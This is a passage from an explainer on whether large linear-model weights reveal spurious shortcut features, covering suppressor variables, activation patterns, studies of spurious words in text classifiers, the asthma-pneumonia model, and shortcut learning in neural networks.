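Standardising within each class removes s₁ and s₂, so the suppressor's weight is |ρ| times the other feature's weight. The ratio is 0.77 for the two channels and 0.71 for breakfast and glucose. With only two features, standardised this way, a suppressor can't get a larger weight than the feature it corrects, because a correlation can't exceed 1. Standardising over the whole dataset, which is more common, lowers the ratio further because the gap between the classes adds to channel 1's standard deviation. The weights become 12.9 for channel 1 and 5.5 for channel 2.

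### One suppressor for ten features

Standardising no longer protects against large weights on unrelated features when several features share the same noise. Suppose ten measurements from a photograph all vary with the lighting, and another feature records the lighting, which is unrelated to the label. Within a class, every feature has a standard deviation of 1. Each measurement's mean differs by 1 between the classes. Each measurement also has a correlation of 0.5 with the lighting, and the rest of its noise is independent of everything else.

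After the model subtracts the effect of lighting, each measurement has a variance of 0.75, so its weight is 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.33. Subtracting that effect from one measurement adds −0.5 × 1.33, or −0.67, to the weight on the lighting feature. With ten measurements, the total weight on lighting is −6.67.

| Measurements affected by lighting | Weight on each | Weight on lighting | Twice-the-mean cutoff | Flagged |
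|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 2.00 | Nothing |
| 2 | 1.33 | −1.33 | 2.67 | Nothing |
| 6 | 1.33 | −4.00 | 3.43 | Lighting |
| 10 | 1.33 | −6.67 | 3.64 | Lighting |

With ten measurements, lighting has five times the weight of any other feature, and the screen flags only lighting. This time, the difference in weight is not due to units.

All the information about the label comes from the ten measurements, but deleting features to see which ones matter would seem to confirm the flag on the lighting feature. Refitting the model without that feature lowers its accuracy from 96.6% to 81.0%, whereas deleting one of the measurements lowers it only to 95.8%. An auditor could easily conclude from these results that the model's success depends on a lighting shortcut.

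### Turning weights into activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights into what they call an activation pattern. The calculation multiplies the weight vector by the covariance matrix of the data:

a = Σₓw

Here Σₓ covers both classes together, so it includes the gap between them as well as the variation within each class. Each entry of a is the covariance between one feature and the model's total score. (The full formula also divides by the variance of the score, which doesn't affect the proportions.)

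In the two-channel example, the variance of channel 1 over both classes is 1.02 + 1.5², or 3.27. The other entries of the matrix stay the same because channel 2 has no gap. The pattern is

channel 1: 3.27 × 7.14 − 0.30 × 14.29 = 19.1

channel 2: −0.30 × 7.14 + 0.15 × 14.29 = 0

Channel 2's value becomes zero. The lighting feature's value does too, because its positive covariance with the ten measurements exactly offsets its negative weight: 10 × 0.5 × 1.33 − 6.67 = 0.

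The pattern shows which features vary together with the model's score. In both examples it is proportional to the gaps between the class averages, so an analyst could get the same ranking by comparing the classes one feature at a time, without training a model. Haufe and colleagues point this out for linear discriminant analysis and ordinary least squares. With a penalty or a different loss function, such as logistic regression's, the pattern is only approximately proportional to the gaps.

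An activation pattern therefore shows association but not how much the model relies on a feature. This helps with proxies that split their weight, since each of the ten hospital proxies would score twice as high as the core feature. But the pattern can give a high score to a feature the model doesn't use, and it can't distinguish shortcuts from core features.

Units matter here too, in the opposite direction. Changing a length from metres to millimetres multiplies its entry in the pattern by 1,000. Electrodes all measure voltage, so units are not much of a problem in brain recordings. For a table of ages and incomes, an analyst could divide each entry by its feature's standard deviation, which turns the covariances into correlations up to a common factor. But noise lowers a feature's correlation even if its signal is strong.

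Haufe and colleagues tested all this on simulated data with 64 channels arranged in an 8-by-8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a strong distractor, unrelated to the label, appeared in the upper-left and upper-right corners. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each and compared several maps with the true location of the signal:

| Map | Average correlation with the true signal |
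|---|---|
| Logistic regression weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights with an L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights with an L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the label | 0.87 |
| Activation patterns | 0.96 to 0.99 |

All three sets of weights were large in the upper-right corner, where there was no signal. Those weights varied very little between datasets, and Haufe and colleagues note that a statistical test would find them significantly different from zero. Collecting more data or dividing by standard errors therefore doesn't get rid of a suppressor. An L1 penalty doesn't reliably do so either, because the model predicts less well without the suppressor.

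### Do suppressors reach the top of the ranking?

The distractor made up 60% of the simulated data and the signal only 10%, which is a difficult case. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) objected in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience* that the earlier examples were specific cases with weak signals, and set out to see how often weights mislead in a wider range of conditions.

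One simulation used five minutes of resting activity from electrodes implanted in the brain of a patient with epilepsy, limited to the 38 channels with good recordings. The noise, including the correlations between channels, was therefore real. The simulated experiment had two conditions, A and B, and an artificial signal was added to the A trials. The number of channels with the signal ranged from 2 to all 38, and the signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 8, for 285 combinations.

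For each combination, they trained two kinds of linear classifier and ranked the channels by average absolute weight. One was a support vector machine, a standard method that separates the classes with a wide margin. The other grouped the weights by channel and favoured using few channels.

Channels without the signal sometimes got substantial weight, mainly when the signal was weak. They rarely ranked in the top ten, especially when the signal was strong and present in many channels. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can, in some cases, be trusted to show where the signal is. They found that testing one channel at a time, often treated as the safe alternative, also produced false positives when the signal was strong.

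This is good evidence that suppressors don't ruin every ranking, but it is less reassuring for someone looking for a few shortcuts among many features. If only two channels contain the signal and the model gives every channel some weight, at least eight of the top ten must be false positives. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda say that typically only 2% to 20% of channels in real recordings respond selectively to something like a face, which would be at most seven of their 38 channels.

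They acknowledge that they didn't vary the correlations between channels, although those correlations determine how useful a suppressor is. They also say it is hard to know which simulated case a real dataset resembles. An analyst can't measure the strength of the true signal separately from everything else, so the result doesn't provide a rule for when to trust a ranking.

### Later benchmarks and non-linear models

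In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) turned the 64-channel simulation into a benchmark for methods that explain a model's predictions. They trained logistic regressions on 8-by-8-pixel images and checked whether each method ranked the pixels associated with the label above the rest. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

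Activation patterns scored close to 1 when the signal was strong. Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much the model's errors increase, levelled off at about 0.6. In one dataset, it gave much more importance to the corner with only the distractor than to the corner with only the signal. LIME, which fits a small linear model around a single prediction, also scored about 0.6. Weights also highlighted the distractor, as they had in the original simulation.

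The theoretical paper by Wilming and colleagues explains these results with formulas for the two-feature case. Weights, permutation importance, LIME and the usual version of SHAP (another popular explanation method) all give the suppressor some importance whenever the two features are correlated. Counterfactual explanations, which find the smallest change to an input that would flip the prediction, also give it some importance, because that change involves both features. The methods that give the suppressor zero importance all use the correlations in the training data, whereas most of the others use only the model.

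An activation pattern is harder to build for a non-linear model because the relevant features can differ between inputs. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, a method that approximates the model near one input with a linear model, then computes the linear model's pattern from training examples close to that input.

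Their toy example combines a suppressor with the kind of label that logistic regression can't learn. There are two signals, s₁ and s₂, and the label depends on whether they have the same sign. The model sees x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, so the best classifier looks at the sign of

(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃)

At most inputs, the slope of this product with respect to x₃ isn't zero, so methods based on local weights give x₃ importance. PatternLocal gives it almost none, because the covariance of x₃ with the local model's output is (w₁ − w₂ + w₃) times the variance of d, and the local weights always satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0.

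Gjølbye and colleagues also tried PatternLocal on images of simple shapes in noise. It clearly beat the other explanation methods on the non-linear tasks, but the result was mixed when the shapes could move and rotate and the background noise was spatially correlated. In that case, simple edge-detection filters, which don't examine the model, did as well or better. The researchers also tuned every method's settings on images for which they knew the right answer, and someone auditing a real model wouldn't have such images. PatternLocal also needs enough training examples similar to each input.

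Patterns are also useful inside neural networks, where researchers often represent a concept, such as "striped", by a direction in the network's internal activity. They usually find the direction by training a linear classifier on examples with and without the concept and taking its weights, so the direction includes suppressors. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) instead uses the covariance of each internal feature with the concept label, which is less sensitive to noise than the classifier's weights. For a yes-or-no concept, this reduces to the difference between the average activity with and without the concept.

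Martin and Haufe argue that these one-feature-at-a-time remedies remove suppressors but also miss features that matter only in combination, such as the two coin flips described earlier. Their alternative, cc-Shapley, measures how much a feature would reveal about the label if someone set the other features to chosen values instead of just observing them. If a doctor could set a patient's glucose directly, the reading would no longer depend on diabetes or breakfast, so knowing what the patient ate would reveal nothing about diabetes. The method therefore gives carbohydrate no importance. However, an analyst has to know which variables cause which to use it, and generally can't determine that from the data alone.

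### False alarm or real reliance?

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum requirement for explanation methods, the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature it marks as important is associated with the label. Linear-model weights do not have this property, and neither does a screen based on them. A shortcut, by definition, predicts the label in the training data, so flagging a pure suppressor, which is not associated with the label, is a false alarm.

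The weight still accurately measures reliance. In the breakfast example, adding 10 grams of carbohydrate to a patient's record without changing the glucose reading lowers the predicted log-odds of diabetes by 1.6. If the patient actually eats 10 more grams, glucose rises by 4, which adds 1.6 to the log-odds. The carbohydrate term subtracts the same 1.6, so the model's reliance on carbohydrate keeps breakfast from changing the prediction.

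Haufe and colleagues therefore question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. The question is most delicate for protected attributes such as sex or race. Suppose a hiring test gives one group lower scores for reasons unrelated to job performance. A model could put weight on group membership to correct the scores, and an auditor who saw only the weight might conclude that the model discriminates. Deleting the group column would then bring back the test's bias. But a weight of the same size could also mean that the model treats group membership itself as evidence about performance, and the auditor can't tell which is happening from the weight alone.

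The strongest reason not to dismiss a suppressor is that the correction depends on a stable relation between the two features. Take the two-channel model and suppose that the noise in the channels becomes uncorrelated, or that the correlation changes sign, while the averages and variances stay the same:

| Correlation between the channels | Accuracy with both channels | Accuracy with channel 1 alone |
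|---|---|---|
| −0.77, as in training | 99.0% | 93.1% |
| 0 | 88.1% | 93.1% |
| +0.77 | 81.4% | 93.1% |

The ten-measurement model is even more fragile. If the lighting sensor breaks and returns unrelated values with the same spread, accuracy falls from 96.6% to 74.5%, below the 81.0% of a model trained without the sensor. A suppressor can therefore make a model work in training and fail elsewhere, as a shortcut can, even though the suppressor does not predict the label at all on its own.

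An experiment on real images suggests that this danger may often be smaller than the danger from a shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, some with a translucent watermark. In one training set, the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a shortcut. In another, it was on half of each, so it was unrelated to the label, but a network could still benefit from recognising it and correcting the pixels underneath.

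The performance measure was the chance that a network rates a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat. The networks trained with the shortcut scored 92% on pictures like those in their training set, 79% when the watermark was equally common on both animals and 86% when there was no watermark. The networks trained with the uninformative watermark scored about 89% on all three test sets. This doesn't prove that those networks used the watermark as a suppressor. The tests also changed how often the watermark appeared but not how it altered the pixels beneath it, which is the change most likely to make such a correction fail.

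An auditor can reduce false alarms by comparing each flagged feature's weight with its association with the label. Wilming and colleagues suggest something similar in their benchmark paper, keeping only the features that both influence the model and are associated with the label. This would remove the flags from the lighting feature and channel 2. It works less well for features that are partly suppressors. In the earlier example, the proxy with a gap of 0.5 and a weight of −0.83 was associated with the label but got most of its weight by cancelling noise.

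A suppressor can help an auditor find a shortcut even after the comparison has cleared it. Haufe and colleagues point out that nonzero weights on two channels show only that at least one of them contains the signal. That signal could itself be a shortcut. If an X-ray model relies on the hospital's lettering in the corner of the picture, it may also put weight on the exposure setting because that makes the lettering easier to detect. The comparison would clear the exposure setting, which has no association with the disease, but checking which features it corrects would lead the auditor to the lettering.

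## Does a large weight show that a feature is spurious?

Suppose the features are on comparable scales, the dataset is large, there are no undetected proxies, and the flagged feature is associated with the label, so it isn't a pure suppressor. A large weight then shows that the model relies on the feature, but not whether it should.

The most direct evidence comes from Wang and Culotta (2020), *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*. They took the words with the largest weights in four text classifiers and had people judge which ones were spurious. The share judged spurious ranged from 34% to 62% across the classifiers.

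### Judging the high-weight words

Two of the classifiers sorted sentences from film reviews and Kindle book reviews into positive and negative. The other two detected toxic language in Wikipedia discussions and in tweets. All four were logistic regressions on word counts, trained on equal numbers of examples from each class. Wang and Culotta kept every word with an absolute weight above 1.0. For the tweets, they lowered the threshold to 0.7 to get a similar number of words. Each dataset yielded 270 to 366 words.

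Two annotators then labelled many of these words. They called a word genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to help determine the label. For example, "masterpiece" is genuine, while "Spielberg" is spurious because the director's films tend to get good reviews but the name expresses no opinion. The annotators agreed on 96% of the words. For the toxicity classifiers, they labelled only words that pointed towards the toxic class.

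| Dataset | Cutoff | Spurious words | Genuine words | Share spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1.0 | 90 | 174 | 34% |
| Kindle reviews | 1.0 | 119 | 100 | 54% |
| Toxic comments | 1.0 | 40 | 73 | 35% |
| Toxic tweets | 0.7 | 72 | 45 | 62% |

Of the 713 labelled words, 321 (45%) were spurious. An auditor who deleted all 713 would have removed more genuine words than spurious ones.

The share also varies too much to serve as a rule of thumb. The two review classifiers had the same task and the same cutoff, but their shares differed by 20 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. Looking only at the largest weights might not help either. In the film reviews, "Seagal", the name of an action star, had a larger weight than "failure".

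Nobody labelled the words below the cutoff, which is an important gap in the study. A large weight is evidence of a shortcut only if spurious words make up a larger share of the words above the cutoff than of those below it. But most words in a review express no opinion, so a word with a large weight could well be more likely than average to be genuine.

### Telling the two kinds of word apart

Wang and Culotta wanted to predict the annotators' verdicts automatically. They looked for pairs of sentences that were nearly the same except for the word in question. To find a pair, they removed the word from a sentence, represented the five words on either side with the language model BERT, and searched for the most similar context in a sentence without the word. They then compared the two sentences' labels.

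For example, the phrase "it's refreshing to see a movie that" came from a positive sentence. Its closest match had "rare" in place of "refreshing" and came from a negative sentence, which suggests that "refreshing" matters. A sentence about Spielberg's direction matched one about the direction of someone called Kevin. Both were positive, which suggests that "Spielberg" doesn't matter. Averaging the difference in labels over all of a word's matches gives an estimate of its effect.

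Some matches are poor, so Wang and Culotta trained a second logistic regression to judge the words. Its inputs included the estimated effect, several measures of how similar the matches were, and the word's weight in the original classifier. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.78 for film reviews, 0.66 for Kindle reviews, 0.82 for toxic comments and 0.69 for toxic tweets. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other dataset for the same task, it scored between 0.70 and 0.74.

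The most useful inputs were the similarity of the closest matches and the estimated effect. In the film-review version, with all inputs standardised, the average similarity had a weight of 1.3 and the estimated effect had a weight of 0.8. Wang and Culotta don't mention the word's original weight among the inputs that helped, but this isn't a fair test of weight size because every word in the experiment already had a large weight. Several inputs also measure similarity in slightly different ways, so their weights have the same problems with correlated features as any others.

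### What deleting the spurious words does

Wang and Culotta then deleted words from the original classifiers, starting with those most likely to be spurious, and tested the classifiers on two groups of sentences. The spurious words point to the right label in the majority group, as when "Spielberg" appears in a positive sentence, and to the wrong label in the minority group.

AUC on the minority group rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 for Kindle reviews. Minority-group accuracy rose by up to 20 points for toxic comments and 30 for toxic tweets. Deletion lowered AUC on the majority group by about 20 points in both review datasets. Combined performance on the two groups gradually fell because the majority group was larger.

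Deleting shortcuts improves average performance only if cases where they mislead are common enough. As a rough guide, if deletion gains 30 points on the minority group and loses 20 on the majority, the average improves only when the minority group makes up more than 40% of cases. If the gain is only 20 points, the minority group must make up more than half. Someone who cares most about the worst-treated group might still accept a lower average, for instance if a toxicity filter is wrongly blocking comments that mention an ethnic group.

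For comparison, Wang and Culotta also deleted high-weight words in random order, which is roughly equivalent to using a weight screen without checking the words it flags. On film reviews, their method did much better than random-order deletion.

### Identical weights, opposite answers

Better statistics can't turn weight size into a test for spuriousness, because the same weights can arise whichever feature is the legitimate one.

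Take two yes-or-no features, A and B. In the training data, A matches the label 90% of the time and B matches it 80% of the time. The classes are equally common, and within each class the features are independent. The logistic regression weights are then

A: 2 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 4.39

B: 2 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 2.77

When the features disagree, the model follows A, so its accuracy is 90%. Now suppose that one of the features is a shortcut and that in new data it becomes a coin flip, while the other feature works as before. An auditor who flags the larger weight will delete A and refit the model on the same training data:

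| Test data | Accuracy with both features | Accuracy after deleting A |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 90% | 80% |
| New data, if B was the shortcut | 90% | 50% |
| New data, if A was the shortcut | 50% | 80% |

The auditor's decision fixes the model in one case and ruins it in the other, even though the weights are identical. Any rule based only on the weights, whether a cutoff, a ranking or a ratio, must therefore flag the same feature in both cases. Collecting more data from the same source doesn't help, because the training distribution is also identical.

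If A is a shadow on the lung and B is the type of scanner, we can easily tell that B is the spurious feature, but only because the names let us apply medical knowledge. Data from another hospital or an experiment that changes one feature could also show which feature is spurious.

This argument shows that a large weight doesn't prove a feature is spurious, but a large weight would still be a useful clue if shortcuts usually had the largest weights in practice. Rodriguez-Alvarez assumes something like this in arguing that shortcuts are simple and real causes are complicated, but Wang and Culotta's results suggest that a large weight is weak evidence when the features are words.

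*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about the spurious correlation, an analyst can recover a spurious factor from how a network's weights change during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower dataset. The analyst still needs outside knowledge to judge whether those assumptions hold, including the assumption that the correlation isn't a natural one. When they fail, the theorem guarantees nothing, and the paper recommends inspecting the largest changes and making "a domain-informed judgment".

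### What counts as spurious?

Wang and Culotta's annotators used common sense to judge which words were spurious. Other researchers would sort the same words differently, so the success rate of a weight screen depends partly on how "spurious" is defined.

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed how machine-learning researchers use the term and found that very few rely on causal definitions. Researchers instead ask whether a feature is relevant to the task, whether it will keep working on new data, whether a human would use it, or whether using it could cause harm.

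These tests can disagree with the statistical definition and with each other. For example, the size of the tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, yet a model could predict tides from brightness reliably.

Under most of these definitions, a spurious feature can even predict the label perfectly, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out.

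*UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, has one of the broadest definitions of a spurious feature. It counts any attribute that changes the probability of a label in the training data, and separately investigates which of these attributes the model relies on. By this definition, every flagged feature that is associated with the label is spurious, so the flag doesn't show whether the feature is a legitimate basis for prediction.

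In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion about tasks meant to test whether a machine understands language. They argue that no single word in such a task should reveal the label. "Amazing" often appears in positive reviews, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, which a competent reader would take into account. Its correlation with positive reviews is therefore an artefact, like that of "Spielberg". They accept that a practical review classifier should use "amazing", so the word is spurious only if the aim is to test understanding.

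Gardner and colleagues also model how such artefacts arise. Suppose the people collecting examples reject a fraction r of the negative ones that contain a certain word. If the word was initially equally common in both classes, a fraction 1/(2 − r) of the remaining examples that contain it are positive, so the odds of a positive label are 1/(1 − r). For a rare word that is unrelated to the other words, the logistic regression weight is then about −ln(1 − r). A weight of 1, Wang and Culotta's usual cutoff, corresponds to rejecting 63% of the negative examples that contain the word.

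Much milder biases can matter. Gardner and colleagues use a significance test that accounts for how often a word appears, rather than a cutoff on the size of its weight. With two classes and a strict threshold of five standard errors, a word that appears 100 times is flagged if 75% of its appearances are in one class, which corresponds to a weight of about 1.1. For a word that appears 10,000 times, the threshold is only 52.5%, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.1.

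They applied the test to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The test flagged words including "for", "to" and "near", which a cutoff on weight size would probably miss.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that these correlations aren't all alike. In a dataset whose reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive sentiment. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the sentiment positive, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it negative. We can also easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Eisenstein is most concerned about words like "pizza", which are associated with the label even though replacing them leaves the label unchanged.

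Eisenstein's toy model of restaurant reviews makes it possible to work out what logistic regression would do. Each sentence has a food (pizza or sushi), a verb that may be negated, and a positive or negative adjective. The verb and adjective together determine the sentiment. The food has no effect on it, but it can be correlated with it. Suppose that negation is equally common in positive and negative sentences:

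| Data | Weight on "pizza" | Weight on a positive adjective | Weight on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of pizza sentences and 25% of sushi sentences are positive; half of all sentences have a negation | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Food is unrelated to sentiment; 10% of sentences have a negation | 0 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 75% of pizza sentences and 25% of sushi sentences are positive; 10% of sentences have a negation | 2.2 | 4.4 | 0 |

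Changing the adjective can change the sentiment in all of these datasets, so the adjective is genuine by Eisenstein's criterion. "Pizza" is spurious in the first and third, where it is associated with the sentiment but doesn't affect it. In the second it has no association with the sentiment, so it isn't spurious. A cutoff of 1 flags only the spurious word in the first dataset, only the genuine word in the second, and both in the third. In the first dataset, the verb and adjective get no weight because logistic regression can't represent how they combine, as with the two coin flips.

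Testing whether the label changes when a word changes has a problem with negation. Adding "not" to a sentence often reverses its sentiment, so the label does depend on it. But a model that treats "not" as a sign of a bad review, whatever the rest of the sentence says, is taking a shortcut. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that most spurious features in language tasks are like this one and do affect the label. Neither Gardner's criterion nor Eisenstein's fits them. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the subject.

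A more recent definition depends on the model as well as the data. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, define a shortcut by comparing two features in a particular model. One of their examples uses images of handwritten digits, coloured red or green, where the task is to say whether the digit is at least 5. To find out whether colour is a shortcut relative to the digit, the method has three steps:

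1. Take pairs of images with different colours whose digits are in the same class. Subtract the share of pairs whose true labels match from the share of pairs to which the model gives matching labels.
2. Do the same for pairs with the same colour whose digits are in different classes.
3. Subtract the first result from the second and halve the difference. If the answer is positive, colour is a shortcut relative to the digit.

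For a model that uses only colour, the first result is 0 − 1 = −1 and the second is 1 − 0 = 1, so the bias is 1, the highest possible. For a model that uses only the digit, both results are 0, so the bias is 0. Colour is therefore a shortcut only for the first model, even if both were trained on the same images.

Li and colleagues define a core feature as one that matches the true labels perfectly, and they prove that such a feature can never be a shortcut. This definition is precise, but applying it requires more than the weights. It also requires the true labels of examples on which the core feature and the shortcut conflict. Such examples may be rare or missing in the training data, which is often why the model learned the shortcut.

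### Is capital gain a shortcut?

These definitions can be hard to apply. Rodriguez-Alvarez's screen flagged Capital-Gain in the Adult census data, where the task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. Rodriguez-Alvarez treats the feature as a shortcut, but capital gains may count towards that income.

If the income figure behind the label includes capital gains, the feature measures part of that income. Anyone with a gain of more than $50,000 would then normally be in the high-income class by definition, and it would be a mistake for a model not to use the feature. If the figure excludes gains, as some official measures of income do, the feature is only a sign of wealth. It could still be sensible to use, since people with high incomes can afford more investments.

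It would be easier to decide whether the feature is spurious if the prediction had a purpose. A lender who wants to know what someone will earn next year should probably discount a one-off profit from selling shares, but someone estimating this year's tax revenue should count it. The dataset's creators chose the label to make a benchmark for learning algorithms. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) call the Adult task "contrived" in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* and see little social use for it.

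The $50,000 threshold is also arbitrary. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports that it was at the 76th percentile of individual income in 1994, when the median was $26,000. Capital gains might well be less useful for predicting who earned more than the median, because most people had none and a lower threshold would put more ordinary wage earners in the positive class. If so, the weight on capital gains would change with the threshold, but the reasons for or against using the feature would stay the same.

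The results of Bell and Wang's four tests are mixed. Capital gains are relevant to income, and a person guessing someone's income would want to know about them. Using them also seems less objectionable than using marital status, which the screen left in place. They may generalise poorly, since profits from shares depend on the market in a given year, but Rodriguez-Alvarez didn't test the model on another year. The screen correctly identified a feature that strongly influences the model, but it remains unclear whether that feature is a shortcut.

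### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for reading a model's weights comes from a 1990s medical project, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The aim was to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home.

Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a simpler system, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but when the researchers asked about the rule, the doctors thought it was probably a true pattern, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract of a talk on the project. Hospitals usually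 sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they survived more often than other patients.

A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. The logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing the negative weight on asthma to zero or to a positive number. They could presumably have corrected how the neural network treated asthma too, but they could not tell what else it had learned. The project therefore used models that people could read, including logistic regression, despite their lower accuracy.

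Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of readable model to data on 14,199 of the patients. It replaces each weight with a curve, so risk can rise and fall as a feature increases, and it adds terms for a few combinations of features. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also assigned lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care.

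Reading the weights succeeded here because the sign of the asthma weight contradicted what the doctors knew, not because the weight was large. In the newer model, a very high fever or very low blood pressure can add at least 1 to the log-odds, and both effects make medical sense. Asthma seems to have a much smaller effect, since the paper plots individual features on a scale that stops at −0.4. A ranking by size would therefore have put the legitimate features first.

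The asthma pattern also shows that the same weight can be spurious for one use of a model and not for another. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana said that the original model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to predict what will happen to patients who receive the usual care, and patients with asthma do survive more often with that care. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know the risk without it.

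Caruana recommends leaving suspicious features in during training and editing the model afterwards, whereas the usual weight screen deletes them and retrains. If the researchers had removed asthma first, the model could have shifted some of asthma's influence to correlated features, such as wheezing, where it would have been harder to notice. Editing the asthma weight leaves the other weights unchanged.

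He doesn't recommend linear models for this work, though. His slides tell people in healthcare to avoid linear and logistic regression because "they're not accurate and they lie", and he complains that they sometimes get the sign of an effect wrong. Caruana and colleagues also warn against interpreting their own curves as causal, since adding or removing a feature would change the curves for the other features.

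### Do people notice a bad weight?

The doctors were experts with time to discuss a strange result. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a linear model's weights helps ordinary people catch its mistakes. Across four experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression.

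Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features, bathrooms and floor area, or those two plus six more. Everyone saw the same information about each apartment and, for almost all apartments, the same prediction, so any difference in their answers had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers exploited this flaw by including an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced much too high. A participant who noticed the problem should have given a lower estimate.

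| Experiment | Participants | Effect of showing the weights on correcting the three-bathroom price |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | People corrected it less |
| 2. Prices scaled down to typical US levels | 750 | People corrected it less |
| 3. People estimated the price before seeing the model | 1,000 | No clear difference |
| 4. Without a warning about unusual apartments | 397 | People corrected it less |
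| 4. With a warning | 403 | No clear difference |

Showing people the weights helped them predict the model's output, at least when the model had only two features. But it didn't make them follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where that would have improved their estimates. In three of the experiments, it also made them less likely to correct the model's error on the three-bathroom apartment.

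Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment supports this explanation, because a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed the disadvantage. In the third experiment, people had already thought about each apartment before seeing the weights, which may have had a similar effect.

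The study is only indirect evidence about weight screens. Its participants were members of the public who estimated prices, and they were not asked which weight looked wrong. An auditor looking for shortcuts would pay more attention to the weights and might have expert knowledge. The experiments also tested only one kind of prediction and used a model with no deliberately planted shortcut.

The researchers are a better example of what an auditor does. They read the model's weights, saw that an extra bathroom added an unreasonably large amount to the model's prediction when everything else stayed the same, and designed the three-bathroom apartment around that flaw. They say the flaw would have been harder to find in a model whose workings they couldn't see. The weight was useful because they already had an idea of what a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment is worth.

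## What do linear weights show about a deep network?

The apartment-price model was linear, so its weights fully described how it set a price. Many classifiers are deep networks, which pass each input through a series of layers and can combine features in ways that no weighted sum can match. Auditors still use linear weights to study them. Some fit a logistic regression to the network's training data and assume that the network relies on the same features, but this is only a guess. Others read the weights in the network's final layer, which is usually linear. These weights are part of the network, but they apply to features that the network learned, which have no names.

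### A linear model as a stand-in for the network

Rodriguez-Alvarez's census screen relies on simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple features first. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a version of this for a small network.

Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule called XOR, as in the example of the two coin flips. The third number is the shortcut, which matches the label in most examples and has the opposite sign in the remaining fraction λ. The other numbers are noise.

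As with the coins, logistic regression gives the first two numbers weights of zero. It gives the shortcut a weight of ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.2 when the minority share is 10%. A ranking by weight therefore puts the shortcut first. A neural network can express XOR, so it could classify every example correctly without using the shortcut.

The network in the proof has two layers. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. The second layer multiplies each neuron's output by another weight and averages the results. Stochastic gradient descent, a version of gradient descent that uses a fresh batch of examples at every step, trains both layers together. Training then goes through three phases:

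1. Within a few steps, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as its weight in the second layer. Every neuron now pushes the prediction towards the shortcut's answer.
2. The weights on the shortcut grow exponentially. The weights that detect XOR can also grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a head start that is larger by a factor of about √d.
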